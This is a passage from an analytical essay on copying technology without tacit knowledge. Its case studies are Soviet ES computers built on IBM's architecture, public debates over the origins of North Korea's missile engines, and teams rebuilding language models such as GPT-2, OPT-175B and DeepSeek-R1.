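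By the 1980s the quality of Soviet chips limited which architectures the designers could copy. IBM had extended the System/370 in ways that needed much more circuitry. With the chips available, a Soviet version would have been too large, used too much power and broken down too often. The designers planned three models with denser chips, but hardly any were built because the electronics industry did not mass-produce the chips in time. The first ES computer with experimental chips of this kind appeared in 1988, and the factory assigned to make it refused.

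Copying probably also affected how people learned to design computers. The CIA found no significant improvements in the first Soviet versions of IBM's operating systems. Later teams did more original work, including a Czechoslovak and Hungarian operating system that Przhijalkovskiy calls completely original. They still had to work within an architecture that IBM controlled. In 1986 the government ordered factories to make IBM-compatible personal computers, although the electronics ministry had wanted to use the PDP-11 architecture, which was also American.

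### Would Soviet designs have done better?

The BESM-6 is the usual example in arguments for native designs. It was fast for its time and remained in production until 1983, but its memory was slow and inadequate, its peripherals were unreliable, and most other computers could not use its software. Goodman says it shared many features with the British Atlas, so it was not entirely native either. Its institute later built the Elbrus supercomputers outside the ES programme, and Goodman thought the first of these followed an American Burroughs machine.

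The Elbrus line is the closest test of what would have happened without IBM's architecture, and it also had problems. Later Elbrus models were produced so late that several important customers asked for an ES supercomputer instead. After 1989 the Mikron plant made its dense chips only for an Elbrus machine, which delayed the last large ES computer because both lines needed the same scarce components. A different architecture would not have solved the plastic shortage or made plant managers care more about repairs.

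However, the production figures alone do not show that copying was better. After the leadership committed to the ES series, the project received money, new factories and help from five other countries, all on a scale that the Ural series did not have. Goodman attributes part of the difference between the two series to high-level priority. A Soviet design with the same support might also have sold in the thousands, though its users would have had to write far more of their own software.

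That software was the project's most lasting success. Factories stopped making ES computers in the 1990s, but by one estimate about 5,000 were still running in Russia in 1999. By then, about 1,500 users had replaced theirs with cheap second-hand IBM machines. Former members of the Moscow institute set up companies to move the old ES programs to newer IBM computers.

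## North Korea's missiles and foreign engines

No part of a rocket engine is as easy to copy as IBM's programs, which Soviet engineers could reproduce exactly even when they could not make its chips. Yet North Korea has built missiles around Soviet engine designs since the 1980s, and in 2017 it flew intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) that could reach the United States. Analysts still disagree about whether it copied the engines, bought them or had help from people who knew how to make them. They work mostly from photographs, flight data and government statements, because nobody has been able to interview the North Korean engineers as Collins interviewed the laser builders.

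### Why a specimen is not enough

In a liquid-fuel engine, a pump forces fuel and an oxidiser into a combustion chamber, where they burn to produce thrust (Wertz and Lewis, *North Korea's Ballistic Missile Program*, 2013, updated by Lewis in 2024). The engine has to withstand great heat and pressure, and the burning can become unstable, as it did in NASA's F-1. Someone with a finished engine can measure its parts, but can't easily tell how the makers treated the metal, which tolerances matter or which faults they had to fix.

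The Soviet RD-250, the engine at the centre of the North Korean dispute, had many faults. According to Anatoly Zak's *The RD-250 engine at the center of an international storm*, on RussianSpaceWeb, development began in 1962. Engineers had fired the engine and its upper-stage version 391 times when, around 1964, routine tests of factory-made engines revealed destructive vibrations. Several remedies failed, and the engines passed final certification only at the end of 1967. If someone copied a good specimen, the engine would contain the solution, but the copier might not recognise it, as with the laser builders and their short leads.

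Countries with far more than a single specimen have also struggled to copy missiles. *Can a North Korean ICBM Be Prevented?* (Elleman and Werk, 2016) notes that the Soviet Union spent five years copying the German V-2 and produced an inferior missile, although it had the documents, the production line and many of the German engineers. China needed more than five years to fly its copies of Soviet missiles, even with documents and Soviet advisers. Iraq had between 50 and 100 specimens of a Soviet air-defence missile's engine and still largely failed to duplicate it. These cases show that copying is slow, but the Soviet and Chinese copies eventually flew, and North Korea has been working on copying missiles for more than forty years.

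### The Scuds and Schiller's challenge

North Korea got a few Soviet-made Scud-B missiles from Egypt sometime between 1976 and 1983. It flew its own version, with a range of about 300 km, in April 1984. Up to five more launches followed, of which three succeeded. Longer-range Scuds came next, then a larger missile called the Nodong. North Korea also exported hundreds of Scuds to the Middle East.

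The usual explanation is that North Korean engineers took the Egyptian missiles apart and worked out how to make them. The German missile analyst Markus Schiller (2012) challenged this in *Characterizing the North Korean nuclear missile threat*, a report for the RAND Corporation. He compared the evidence with five hypotheses about the programme and thought the most plausible was "Bluff", in which the programme's main purpose was to look threatening. He was building on Robert Schmucker, who had argued in 1999 that nearly everything in the missiles came from Russia. According to Arms Control Wonk (2010), Schmucker suspected that Russian scientists who had lost their jobs were running the programme, and that the North Koreans did little more than assemble the pieces.

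The main evidence for this view is that North Korea ran too few tests, with too many successes, for a country developing its own missiles. It apparently attempted only two flights of the Nodong, one of which failed, before Iran and Pakistan committed to buying it. The Scuds it exported also looked identical to Soviet ones. Elleman and Werk, who share the sceptics' doubts, add that the Nodong's proportions match those of the nuclear version of the Scud-B, which North Korea never had access to. That version is about 20 cm longer than the conventional one.

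That clue is hard to reconcile with copying from Egyptian samples, and suggests that someone supplied Soviet design information. It does not show whether the information came as drawings, parts or advice. The small number of tests is weaker evidence, because a government that will accept unreliable missiles needs few test flights. Wertz and Lewis list this point among the arguments for domestic production, along with North Korea's heavy investment in machine tools.

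### The specialists of 1992 and the Musudan

In October 1992, Russian authorities at a Moscow airport stopped technical specialists from boarding a flight to North Korea. Some came from the Makeyev design bureau, which had designed a submarine missile known in the West as the SS-N-6. North Korea later built a longer, truck-launched version, which American officials called the Musudan. According to Arms Control Wonk's *What Is North Korea Capable Of?* (2009), it was pretty clear that a Makeyev team had helped.

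The incident is good evidence that North Korea was recruiting people as well as buying hardware. But these people were stopped, and outsiders don't know how many others got through or what they taught. This attempt also came too late to explain the Nodong, which North Korea seems to have first tried to launch in 1990.

North Korea apparently deployed the Musudan years before testing it. When flight tests began in 2016, seven out of eight failed, and CSIS's *North Korea Missile Launch Fails* (2017) counts the other as a partial success. According to Wright's *Analysis of North Korea’s Musudan Missile Test* (2016), that flight, on 21 June, went almost straight up to 1,400 km and came down 400 km from the launch site.

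The cause of the failures is not public. Many happened soon after ignition, which suggests a problem with the engine. The engine's designers had placed it inside the fuel tank to save space in a submarine, and it was much more advanced than anything North Korea had used before. The North Koreans had also lengthened the missile, so even a perfect understanding of the original might not have been enough.

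North Korea's engineers left themselves little time to learn from each failed Musudan test. In June, 38 North's *Three (or Four) Strikes for the Musudan?* (2016) warned that repeating a failed test within a month would almost guarantee another failure. In October, 38 North's *Musudan Could Be Operational Sooner Than Expected* (2016) argued that an aggressive schedule raised the risk of each test but taught the engineers more. The Musudan apparently never flew after 2016, so the June warning has held up better.

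If Makeyev specialists did help in the 1990s, their help was not enough to make the missile reliable two decades later. The knowledge they passed on could have faded in the meantime, since nobody was flying the missile.

### A new engine and a run of successes

North Korea had meanwhile been working on a different engine. It announced a ground test in September 2016 and another on 18 March 2017, which its leader, Kim Jong Un, called the "March 18 Revolution". The first missile to use the engine, the intermediate-range Hwasong-12, failed three times in April and succeeded on 14 May. It flew over Japan in August and September.

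The two-stage Hwasong-14 flew twice in July, reaching heights of about 2,700 and 3,800 km. On flatter paths it would have travelled roughly 7,000 and 9,000 km, well beyond the 5,500 km minimum for an ICBM. The larger Hwasong-15 flew in November. The table lists these flights with earlier and later ones, and counts partial successes as successes.

| Missile or launcher | Period | Main engine | Flights | Failures |
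|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nodong | 1990–93 | Enlarged Scud engine | 2 | 1 |
| Taepodong-2 and Unha | 2006–16 | Cluster of Nodong engines | 5 | 3 |
| Musudan | 2016 | SS-N-6 type | 8 | 7 |
| Hwasong-12 | 2017 | RD-250 type | 6 | 3 |
| Hwasong-14 | 2017 | RD-250 type | 2 | 0 |
| Hwasong-15 | 2017 | RD-250 type | 1 | 0 |
| Chollima-1 satellite launcher | 2023 | Probably RD-250 type | 3 | 2 |
| Hwasong-18 | 2023 | Solid fuel | 3 | 0 |
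| New satellite launcher | 2024 | Liquid oxygen and kerosene | 1 | 1 |

### Where did the 2017 engine come from?

In August 2017, Michael Elleman of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS) argued in *The secret to North Korea's ICBM success* that North Korea had acquired the engine from abroad, probably within the previous two years and through illicit networks in Russia, Ukraine or both.

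Elleman reached this conclusion by elimination. North Korea was not known to have developed any smaller engines that could have led to this one. The engine did not look like any made in the United States, France, China, Japan, India or Iran. Among Soviet engines with similar fuel and thrust, only the RD-250 matched its appearance. But the RD-250 has two combustion chambers that share a pump, and the North Korean missiles used one chamber, which required a new or modified pump. Elleman thought only people with long experience of the RD-250 could have made that change. Those people worked at Energomash, the Russian firm that designed the engine, or at Yuzhnoye, the Ukrainian design bureau whose missile used it, so he concluded that the modified engines came from their factories.

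He also suggested that underpaid staff could have stolen a few dozen engines and sent them to North Korea by train. Yuzhnoye was close to financial collapse, and hundreds of spare engines were probably in poorly guarded stores in Ukraine and Russia.

These two parts of the argument don't fit together well. A thief could take old two-chamber engines from a warehouse, but somebody would still have had to convert them to a single chamber. If a factory did the work, many more people would have known about it. Elleman reported that Western experts had seen a single-chamber version on display at a university near Yuzhnoye, where a local engineer boasted of producing it. That is second-hand testimony, and a display model would not prove that anyone had made working engines in quantity.

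Elleman's timing is also doubtful. He thought the search for a new engine might have begun in 2016, after the Musudan started failing. But Ukraine arrested two North Koreans in 2011 for seeking secret information about rocket engines from a Yuzhnoye employee. In January 2016, before the first Musudan flight, the US Treasury said Iranian technicians had travelled to North Korea in the past several years to work on an "80-ton rocket booster". The engine tested that September had the same claimed thrust. North Korea therefore seems to have been working on such an engine well before it needed to replace the Musudan's.

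#### The denials, and Ukraine's own failure

Ukraine denied being the source of the engines. One senior official, Oleksandr Turchynov, blamed Russian special services for the accusation (Peterson 2017, *Ukraine Says Its Rocket Engines Not Behind North Korea’s Missile Success*). A former deputy production manager for engines at the Yuzhmash factory told Goncharenko (2017, *The source of North Korea's rockets*) that the accusation was "a lie". Both would probably have denied it even if it were true.

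Ukraine's own attempt to make the engine again is better evidence. Yuzhmash stopped making it in 1991 and dismantled the production line three years later. When Ukraine later wanted RD-250s for a new satellite launcher, it could not restart production, even though Yuzhnoye still had the production documents. Zak says the effort lasted more than a decade and cost almost $400 million. An audit of the factory found no combustion chambers fit to fly, and Ukraine eventually bought three old rockets back from Russia.

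This resembles the Fogbank case, except that Ukraine's failure was not due to forgetting alone. Ukrainian engineers told Zak that even with the documents, they constantly needed help from Energomash in Moscow, and political quarrels made that help harder to get. Ukraine also needed an engine reliable enough for paying customers, whereas North Korea could accept more failures.

The episode makes it unlikely that Ukraine was secretly producing a modified RD-250 in the 2010s. It is much weaker evidence against the other possibilities: that the engines came from Russian stores, that they were stolen before the audit, or that a retired engineer may have advised North Korea. Zak's Ukrainian sources thought China was the most likely source of outside help, but they offered only a motive and no direct evidence.

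#### What American officials said

American intelligence agencies agreed with Elleman that the engine belonged to the RD-250 family but did not believe that Russia or Ukraine had sold or transferred any, according to The Diplomat's *North Korea’s New High-Performance Missile Engines* (2017). Officials also told Reuters that North Korea could make such engines itself, as RFE/RL's *North Korea Makes Own Rocket Engines, Does Not Need Ukraine Technology* reported. But The Diplomat's sources said the agencies had not decided whether North Korea was actually making them, or making them alone. One source thought it had probably developed the engine jointly with Iran.

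The officials may have had good intelligence, but they published none of it. Other analysts also rejected the idea that North Korea could not have made the engine. Pollack wrote in *How North Korea makes its missiles* that Elleman's analysis contained crucial mistakes. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Ukraine denies selling North Korea nuclear missile engines* (2017) asked why North Koreans educated in the Soviet Union could not do what Soviet scientists had done sixty years earlier after learning from the Germans.

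Later evidence has strengthened the case for local production, though it doesn't show who made the engines that flew in 2017. In 2023 North Korea released a picture of 28 Hwasong-12s at one factory, and by then it had put engines of the same family into several larger missiles. Elleman had imagined a stock of a few dozen imported engines. North Korea could have imported more, and a photograph can't show that every missile contains a working engine, but a programme that relied on stolen engines would have reason to use them more sparingly.

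### How Schiller's argument has fared

"Bluff" no longer describes the whole programme well. North Korea has since flown several kinds of ICBM and supplied Russia with ballistic missiles for use in Ukraine, which a country that was mainly pretending would not have done. But Schiller's doubts about the Scuds and the Nodong do not depend on these later achievements, and the evidence about those missiles has changed little.

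Test results since 2011 partly support him. NTI's *Reliability of Old vs New Missiles* shows that under Kim Jong Un, North Korea's older missiles were very reliable compared with those still in development. One would expect this difference if the older missiles were essentially Soviet products and the newer ones were not, but one would also expect it between old and new missiles in any country.

The Musudan is more informative, because its failures count against the idea that experienced Russians were still running everything in 2016. The programme could also have had such help earlier and lost it. People who already suspected foreign help can then explain the successes of 2017 by its return, while others can credit a simpler engine and more practice. The test record alone can't show who is right, because skilled local engineers and hidden foreign ones would both produce working missiles.

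### Was the Hwasong-18 a Russian missile?

In April 2023 North Korea flew its first solid-fuel ICBM, the Hwasong-18. A solid-fuel motor has no pump and burns a block of propellant about as firm as a pencil eraser, so crews can launch the missile at shorter notice. The difficulty is mostly in making a very large block that burns properly. The missile flew again in July and December, and all three flights succeeded. 38 North's *Third Successful Launch of North Korea’s Hwasong-18 Solid ICBM* (2023) judged that North Korea now regarded the missile as deployed, after fewer launches than other countries would want.

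That August, Theodore Postol, a retired MIT professor, argued that Russia had probably transferred its Topol-M missile, or the technology for it, to North Korea. In CSIS's *The Transfer of a Russian ICBM to North Korea?*, he cited the two countries' missiles' nearly identical dimensions and flight performance, and the North Korean missile's appearance only months after a ground test of a large motor. He thought the transfer could not have happened without the Russian government's full support.

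Eight analysts, including Allen, Berzak and Jeffrey Lewis, replied in *Errors in Postol's Analysis of the Hwasong-18*. They found that Postol had measured the first stage from a picture in which smoke hid the bottom of it. By their measurements, the first and third stages were longer than the Topol-M's. He had also mistaken the spent second stage, which a Korean caption identified, for a canister of decoys. The launch vehicle also lacked a prominent part of the Russian guidance equipment, and the launch site looked more like those China uses.

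They conceded that correcting some of Postol's other mistakes would help his case. For example, he had given the Topol-M's diameter as 2.2 metres, but it is about 1.9 metres, which is also their estimate for the Hwasong-18. But they built a computer model of a missile that differed from the Topol-M and still matched both Hwasong-18 flights made by then, so similar performance did not show that the two missiles were the same.

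North Korea had made small solid-fuel rockets since the 1970s and began showing much larger motors in 2016. It had been publicly working towards a solid-fuel ICBM since 2017, so the missile did not appear suddenly. North Korea took about six years to get from a large solid motor to an ICBM, while the United States and the Soviet Union had each taken about three.

The reply refutes the claim that Russia handed over a complete Topol-M, but it does not rule out smaller kinds of help, as Allen and colleagues acknowledge. 38 North's *North Korea’s New HS-18 Makes a Solid but Incremental Contribution* (2023) says North Korea has almost certainly obtained substantial know-how about solid fuel from Russian entities since the early 1990s, and probably production equipment from Chinese ones. Schiller told Reuters (*Latest NK missile sparks new debate over possible Russian role*, The Korea Times, 2023)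 that Postol got many things "blatantly wrong" but that there were real signs of Russian involvement. One was that every test had succeeded, on a flight path where debris from a failure might have landed in Japan. He thought nobody would take that risk with an unproven missile. But North Korea had taken a similar risk in 2017, when it sent the Hwasong-12 over Japan after three failures in four flights.

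According to the same story, North Korean hackers spent at least five months of 2022 inside the networks of a major Russian missile developer. If Russia had been giving North Korea everything it wanted, the hackers would have had less reason to break in. Stolen files might also explain some of the resemblance.

North Korea has since produced two successors. The Hwasong-19 flew in October 2024, and the Hwasong-20 appeared in public a year later. *How North Korea's newest 'hypersonic' missile could foil adversary defenses* (Panda, 2026) describes another new missile, which flew in October 2026. This pace is easier to explain if North Korea has its own design teams, whoever trained them.

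### The satellite launchers of 2023 and 2024

The Chollima-1 rocket, whose first stage probably used a cluster of RD-250-type engines, failed to reach orbit in May and August 2023. North Korea blamed the upper stages for both failures. A third attempt succeeded in November. Some people credited Russian advice, because Vladimir Putin had met Kim at a Russian spaceport in September and indicated that Russia would help with satellites. Two months would have been enough time for advisers to review a fault but hardly enough to supply a new rocket, and North Korea might have fixed the problem without them.

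In May 2024 North Korea tried a new launcher that burned kerosene with liquid oxygen, and this failed too. The change was surprising because, as 38 North's *Surpass the Cutting Edge* (2024) points out, rockets based on the existing ICBMs would have cost less and carried less risk, and each launch would have provided more evidence that the missile engines worked. Liquid oxygen gives better performance but is no longer practical for ballistic missiles. The sudden move to unfamiliar propellants makes foreign help more plausible, since Russia has long experience with them. The failure doesn't help identify the source, because a new North Korean engine and a hastily installed foreign one could both fail on a first flight.

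### What the war in Ukraine has added

North Korea has supplied Russia with KN-23 short-range missiles since at least December 2023. This has given North Korean engineers a long series of launches against an enemy trying to stop them, which their own tests could not provide. Van Diepen (2026), in *The KN-23 Goes to War*, weighs reports, almost all from Ukrainian officials, of what the engineers learned.

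Ukrainian prosecutors said about half of the missiles fired in the first months went off course and exploded in the air. All 19 KN-23s launched in North Korea between 2019 and 2024 had apparently reached the ground intact. Van Diepen finds the prosecutors' claim less convincing than reports that the missiles were inaccurate at first and later improved. He thinks it plausible that Russia helped, most likely by overcoming Ukrainian jamming of satellite navigation, which would be much less help than providing a new guidance system.

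Van Diepen thinks North Korea has probably gained more from taking part. Its soldiers have watched Russian crews launch missiles and avoid counterattack, and they likely operated their own launch unit for a time. People usually acquire tacit knowledge this way, though he says the improvement is unproven. He also considers it plausible that Russia has used North Korean production methods for its own Iskander missiles.

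Bremer (2026) reports in *Russia, North Korea signed agreement on protecting classified information* that the two governments have agreed to protect each other's secrets up to Russia's highest level of classification. This would make it easier to share missile designs but is not evidence that anyone has shared them. The partnership may be under strain. On the same day in November 2026, Bremer (2026) reported in *Kyiv claims North Korea temporarily halted arms shipments to Russia over dispute* a Ukrainian claim that North Korea had paused deliveries of KN-23s and shells. North Korea still needs to do its own testing, whatever help it gets. Satellite images suggest that it tested another long-range missile engine that month, as Zwirko (2026) reports in *North Korea appears to have tested ICBM engine*.

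### Engines, drawings, specialists and testing

Finished engines would have been the quickest form of foreign help, because North Korea could have flown a missile without knowing how to make its most difficult part. But it would have depended on foreign suppliers to replace the engines it used, much as Libya did after buying centrifuges. The scale of North Korean production now makes continued reliance on imports unlikely, though the first few engines may have come from abroad and local engineers may have learned from them.

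Drawings would have given North Korea dimensions, materials and the results of years of Soviet testing. The Ukrainian case suggests that drawings alone would not have been enough, because a factory that had once made the RD-250 could not resume production from its own documents. North Korea would have had to get the missing know-how from its earlier work on engines or from people who had it.

Specialists could have told the North Koreans which details of a drawing mattered and what a failed test meant. They would also leave the least evidence, since an adviser can travel quietly and take no hardware. The public evidence of such help consists of little more than the airport incident of 1992 and the American statement about Iranian technicians. An adviser might also bring drawings, so even a confirmed visit would not show whether the North Koreans had succeeded because of the advice or the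 drawings.

North Korea's own testing is the easiest contribution to see, but outsiders see only part of it. They can detect nearly every long-range flight but may miss engine firings on the ground. North Korea announced two firings of the 2017 engine before the first flights, while the Soviet Union had needed hundreds to develop the RD-250. A copier can skip many of those because the design already works, but it must still check that its own factory has made the engine properly. If North Korea really fired the engine only a few times, it must have had a great deal of outside help, but it may have needed much less if it carried out many more firings in secret. The three failures of April 2017 show that its engineers still had something to learn, even if only how to fit a good engine into a new missile.

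Public evidence can therefore identify an engine's family with some confidence, and can rule out a claim as specific as Postol's. It cannot show whether foreign help came as drawings or advice, or how much the North Koreans worked out for themselves. If investigators recovered one of the 2017 engines from the sea, its metal and markings might show who had made it, but probably not who had taught the makers.

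## Rebuilding language models from published accounts

Teams that rebuild language models often publish what went wrong, so their difficulties are much better documented than those of North Korea's engineers.

A training run needs data, code, settings, processors and people. The data are mostly text, which a program splits into tokens (words or pieces of words). The code has the model predict each next token, then adjusts the model's weights to improve its predictions. The settings include the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. A large model doesn't fit on one processor, so the code also divides the work among hundreds or thousands of them. It regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights from which the run can resume after a failure. People watch the loss, a measure of how badly the model is predicting, and decide what to do when it rises sharply or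 a machine breaks. In *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer*, a lecture for Argonne National Laboratory, Foreman (2026) planned to spend about 30 minutes on starting a run and 60 on keeping it going to the end.

### GPT-2 in 2019

The first two rebuilds are now mainly of historical interest, since both copied models far weaker than today's. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but delayed releasing the largest version, with 1.5 billion weights, for fear of misuse. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues pointed out in *OpenGPT-2* that the delay would help only if the model was hard to replicate. To show that it wasn't, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language modelling trained their own version before OpenAI released the original that November.

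OpenAI had published a paper and some smaller versions of GPT-2. The students took their code from Grover, a similar model built by other researchers, and changed it to match GPT-2's training objective. They kept Grover's settings almost unchanged, so they benefited from choices that others had already found to work.

The students had to guess how OpenAI had cleaned its data. The paper explained that the text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, but gave few details of the filtering. The students removed Wikipedia, near-duplicates and anything shorter than 128 tokens. A sample of the original data that later became public contained documents as short as 40 tokens and none longer than 1,024, so they had set the minimum too high and missed the maximum. Like the exact curve of the laser electrodes, OpenAI's exact filter seems to have mattered little, because the students'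 model predicted most of the test texts about as well as GPT-2 did.

The students tried several times to contact the GPT-2 researchers about the model and its evaluation, without success, so this is a clear case of replication without contact. They put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They don't say how long the work took, but it must have been less than nine months.

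Another person who rebuilt GPT-2 had more trouble. *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* describes the documentation for Google's processors and software as a "sprawling mess of overlapping and confusing articles". In *Addendum*, the same rebuilder admits that the model differed from OpenAI's because some details were missing, and that the evaluation contained beginner's mistakes, such as mixing training data with test data. It takes some skill to find out how good a rebuilt language model is, because a slightly inferior one still produces text, whereas a TEA laser either fires or does not.

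Anyone who later followed instructions from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy could skip most of what the students had to work out. A blog post, *28th May 2024* (2024), describes his program of about 4,000 lines, which could train the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20. The students built a version twelve times larger, so the two costs aren't directly comparable.

### OPT-175B in 2022

In a 2020 paper, OpenAI described GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Outsiders could pay to use GPT-3 but could not download its weights. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at Meta tried to roughly match GPT-3's size and performance with a model called OPT-175B.

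The team took most of its settings from the GPT-3 paper and the method for choosing the starting weights from code published by the chipmaker NVIDIA. It combined several public data collections but dropped parts of one, the Pile, because they seemed to make smaller trial models unstable. The GPT-3 paper could not have covered this problem because it was published before the Pile existed.

Meta's training run used 992 processors. Over about two months, hardware failures led to at least 35 manual restarts and the replacement of more than 100 machines. Zhang and colleagues estimate more than 70 automatic restarts as well. For each manual restart, engineers paused the run, tested the machines, removed the faulty ones and resumed from the last checkpoint. According to *OPT-175B*, a page of notes on the run, the system was doing useful work only 52–59% of the time. At the speed Meta reported, the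 calculation would have taken about 34 days without interruptions, but it took 56 or 63 days, depending on how one counts.

The loss also diverged several times, shooting up instead of continuing to fall. The team found it could usually recover by going back to an earlier checkpoint and lowering the learning rate. It looked for checkpoints where two internal warning indicators were still normal. Early in the run, it also lowered a limit on the size of the weight adjustments from 1.0 to 0.3. At one point it switched to a simpler method of updating the weights, but progress soon stalled and the team switched back.

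Zhang and colleagues say that papers generally leave out such details, probably because properly testing changes made mid-run would require spending far more on computing. To learn whether a lower limit had helped, the team would have had to repeat part of the run without it. Their record therefore shows what they did but often not whether it was necessary. Better writing would not have told readers this, because nobody knew it.

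Meta published a 114-page logbook written by the engineers on call while it trained OPT-175B. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) says the company wanted to help others build on the work and to show the "human overhead" of unstable training. The paper credits ten people with training and monitoring the model, while a forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*, describes the logbook as a record of round-the-clock work by nine. The counts of restarts and replaced machines are close to the second-order measure of skill that Collins wanted scientists to publish.

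#### How close was the copy?

Zhang and colleagues compared OPT with GPT-3 on 16 standard language tasks. Without worked examples, OPT roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. On the other three, both models behaved erratically, probably because the tests were small. With examples, OPT's average was close to GPT-3's but somewhat lower. This shortfall matters because OpenAI had presented learning from a few examples as GPT-3's main achievement.

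Some of the differences may have come from how the models were tested. On one reading task, the team could not reproduce GPT-3's published score even when it ran GPT-3 itself through OpenAI's paid service. A low score for OPT on that task could therefore mean that the model was worse or that it was tested differently.

OPT also behaved differently from GPT-3, even though the team had copied GPT-3's settings. It was more likely to produce toxic text, and the team suspected that the unmoderated social media posts in its training data were the cause.

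OPT came out two years after the GPT-3 paper. Meta did not say what the training cost, but 992 processors running for 56 to 63 days is 1.3 to 1.5 million processor-hours. The team estimated the run's carbon emissions at 75 tons, or roughly twice that including trial runs, smaller models and downtime.

The paper mentions no help from OpenAI. But Meta had already trained language models of up to 13 billion weights, and even larger ones that use only some of their weights at a time, so its researchers probably already had much of the necessary tacit knowledge.

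### DeepSeek-R1 and DAPO in 2025

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), describes how the company trained an existing language model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and gets a reward for correct answers. The method works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to a question.
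2. A program checks each answer *i* and gives it a reward, r(i).
3. The program works out each answer's advantage, which is how much better it did than the rest of its group: A(i) = (r(i) − mean) / standard deviation.
4. The training code makes the tokens in above-average answers more likely and those in below-average answers less likely. A setting called ε limits how far each probability can move in one update.

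DeepSeek published the formulas, the reward rules, the instructions it gave the model and the finished weights, but not the code or problems used in training. The original report also gave no value for ε. Other teams did have a useful target, because DeepSeek had applied the method to Qwen2.5-32B, a model anyone could download. The result scored 47% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students. R1 itself, which started from a much larger model, scored 79.8%.

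In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), a team from ByteDance and two universities, started from the same Qwen model. They got only 30% with a plain version of the method, then made five cumulative changes.

| Change | Problem it addressed | AIME score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (plain version) | – | 30 |
| Ignore answers cut off at the length limit | Sound reasoning lost marks for being long | 36 |
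| Raise the upper limit on probability changes | Answers became nearly identical | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | The model needed a signal to keep answers shorter | 41 |
| Give every token equal weight | Tokens in long answers counted for less | 42 |
| Skip questions with all answers right or all wrong | Such questions taught the model nothing | 50 |

Simple arithmetic explains two of these problems. With the usual ε of 0.2, a probability can rise by at most a fifth in one update. A token with a probability of 0.01 can therefore reach only 0.012, while one at 0.9 has a limit of 1.08, which has no effect because a probability can't exceed 1. The limit held back unlikely tokens much more than likely ones, so the model could hardly try anything new. The team raised the upper limit to 0.28 and left the lower one at 0.2. The skipped questions result from the formula for the advantage.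 If all the answers in a group are right, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero.

The team published its results on 17 March 2025, less than eight weeks after DeepSeek's report. Its training took half as many steps as DeepSeek's. The last of the five changes added eight points, but it was tested only in combination with the other four, so its effect alone might have been larger or smaller.

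#### Were these the details DeepSeek left out?

Yu and colleagues suspected that DeepSeek had omitted critical details, partly because other groups were also struggling to reproduce its results. A later, longer version of *DeepSeek-R1* gives the main settings for the Qwen run in one short paragraph, which still omits the value of ε. The settings suggest that DeepSeek achieved its result differently. It let answers run to 32,768 tokens, compared with 20,480 for the ByteDance team, so it probably had less trouble with answers being cut off. It also penalised the model for drifting too far from a reference copy, which it replaced every 400 steps, whereas the ByteDance team dropped this penalty.

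The ByteDance team therefore seems to have found its own way to reach the score rather than recovering DeepSeek's method. The two teams also used different training problems, which could explain part of the original gap.

Yu and colleagues report no contact with DeepSeek and thank only people at ByteDance. They might have left out an informal conversation, but their changes are so specific, and they describe the failures that led to them in such detail, that they probably worked the changes out themselves. They don't report how many processors they used or what the processors cost. DeepSeek later put the cost of training R1 at $294,000, not counting the language model it started from.

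The paper also warns that the effects of small changes to the data or settings can grow during training, and that well-reasoned improvements often don't work as expected. It recommends tracking the length of the answers, the reward and the variety of the model's choices. The final reward on the training problems often had little to do with the test score, so the reward alone was a poor guide. The team released its code and data so that later groups would not have to rediscover all this.

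### Which kinds of knowledge were missing?

Most of the missing details were what Collins calls concealed knowledge, left out to save space or keep secrets. OpenAI could have described its filtering in a paragraph, and DeepSeek eventually described its settings in one.

The problem with overlong answers looks more like mismatched salience, since a team with a generous length limit might not think to mention it to a team with a stricter one, which might not think to ask. The advice on what to watch during a run is also a case of mismatched salience. It resembles the short suspensions in Glasgow, except that the ByteDance team found the answer in its own measurements instead of learning it from a visitor.

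Zhang and colleagues expected their paper to contain unrecognized gaps. They describe their code as the "final source of truth" because the paper might omit details that they thought were standard or had overlooked. People who run the code get those details without having to notice them. The students who rebuilt GPT-2 may have got similar details from Grover's code.

There is less sign of ostensive knowledge, which people have to demonstrate. Engineers presumably get better at recognising an unhealthy run by seeing many of them, but a logbook can include the graphs from those runs. *ML Engineering* (2024) calls public logbooks one of the best sources for learning to handle instability and choose settings. The OPT team stated its criteria for choosing a checkpoint, though its paper gives no general rule for how far to lower the learning rate afterwards.

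None of the three cases shows that the copiers needed uncognized knowledge they lacked. Nearly all of the missing knowledge was what Collins's later scheme calls relational, meaning that someone could have written it down.

### Fully documented runs by late 2026

Some groups now publish the data, the code and many of the checkpoints from a training run along with the finished model. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes a model of 65 billion weights trained on 480 processors. Hardware problems occurred almost every week, and a single failed processor meant restarting the whole job. The team kept four spare machines for the 60 in use and saved 360 checkpoints so that a restart would lose little work. A newcomer could copy these precautions from the paper.

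Another well-documented model is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses public checkpoints from all three stages of its training. Those from the first stage range from before the first step to step 1,413,814. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares checkpoints from Olmo 3 and several other open models to find the order in which they acquire skills. People retraining such a model could use the checkpoints to see roughly when their own run began to go wrong, whereas Harrison had only a finished laser to compare with his second one as he built it.

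These models are not among the strongest, whose developers disclose much less. *What Carries Forward?* (2026) examined what 41 model releases disclosed about their initial training. All 14 that it classed as open-source or reproducible provided the training code and a way to reproduce the data. None of the 27 that released weights without the full recipe provided either. Even with an open release, a team planning to copy the model would usually have the recipe but not the second-order measure of skill, which is knowing how hard the work is. Only two of the 41 releases adequately documented how much computing the final training used, and only two how long development took.

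The remaining limits these developers describe have more to do with hardware than with skills they couldn't put into words. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) provides the text, code and settings for some small models, which each take 10 or 11 hours to train on one processor. It warns that retraining them on a different device will not give exactly the same numbers. Anyone who needs an identical model must copy the weights. For most other purposes, a model that performs equally well is good enough.

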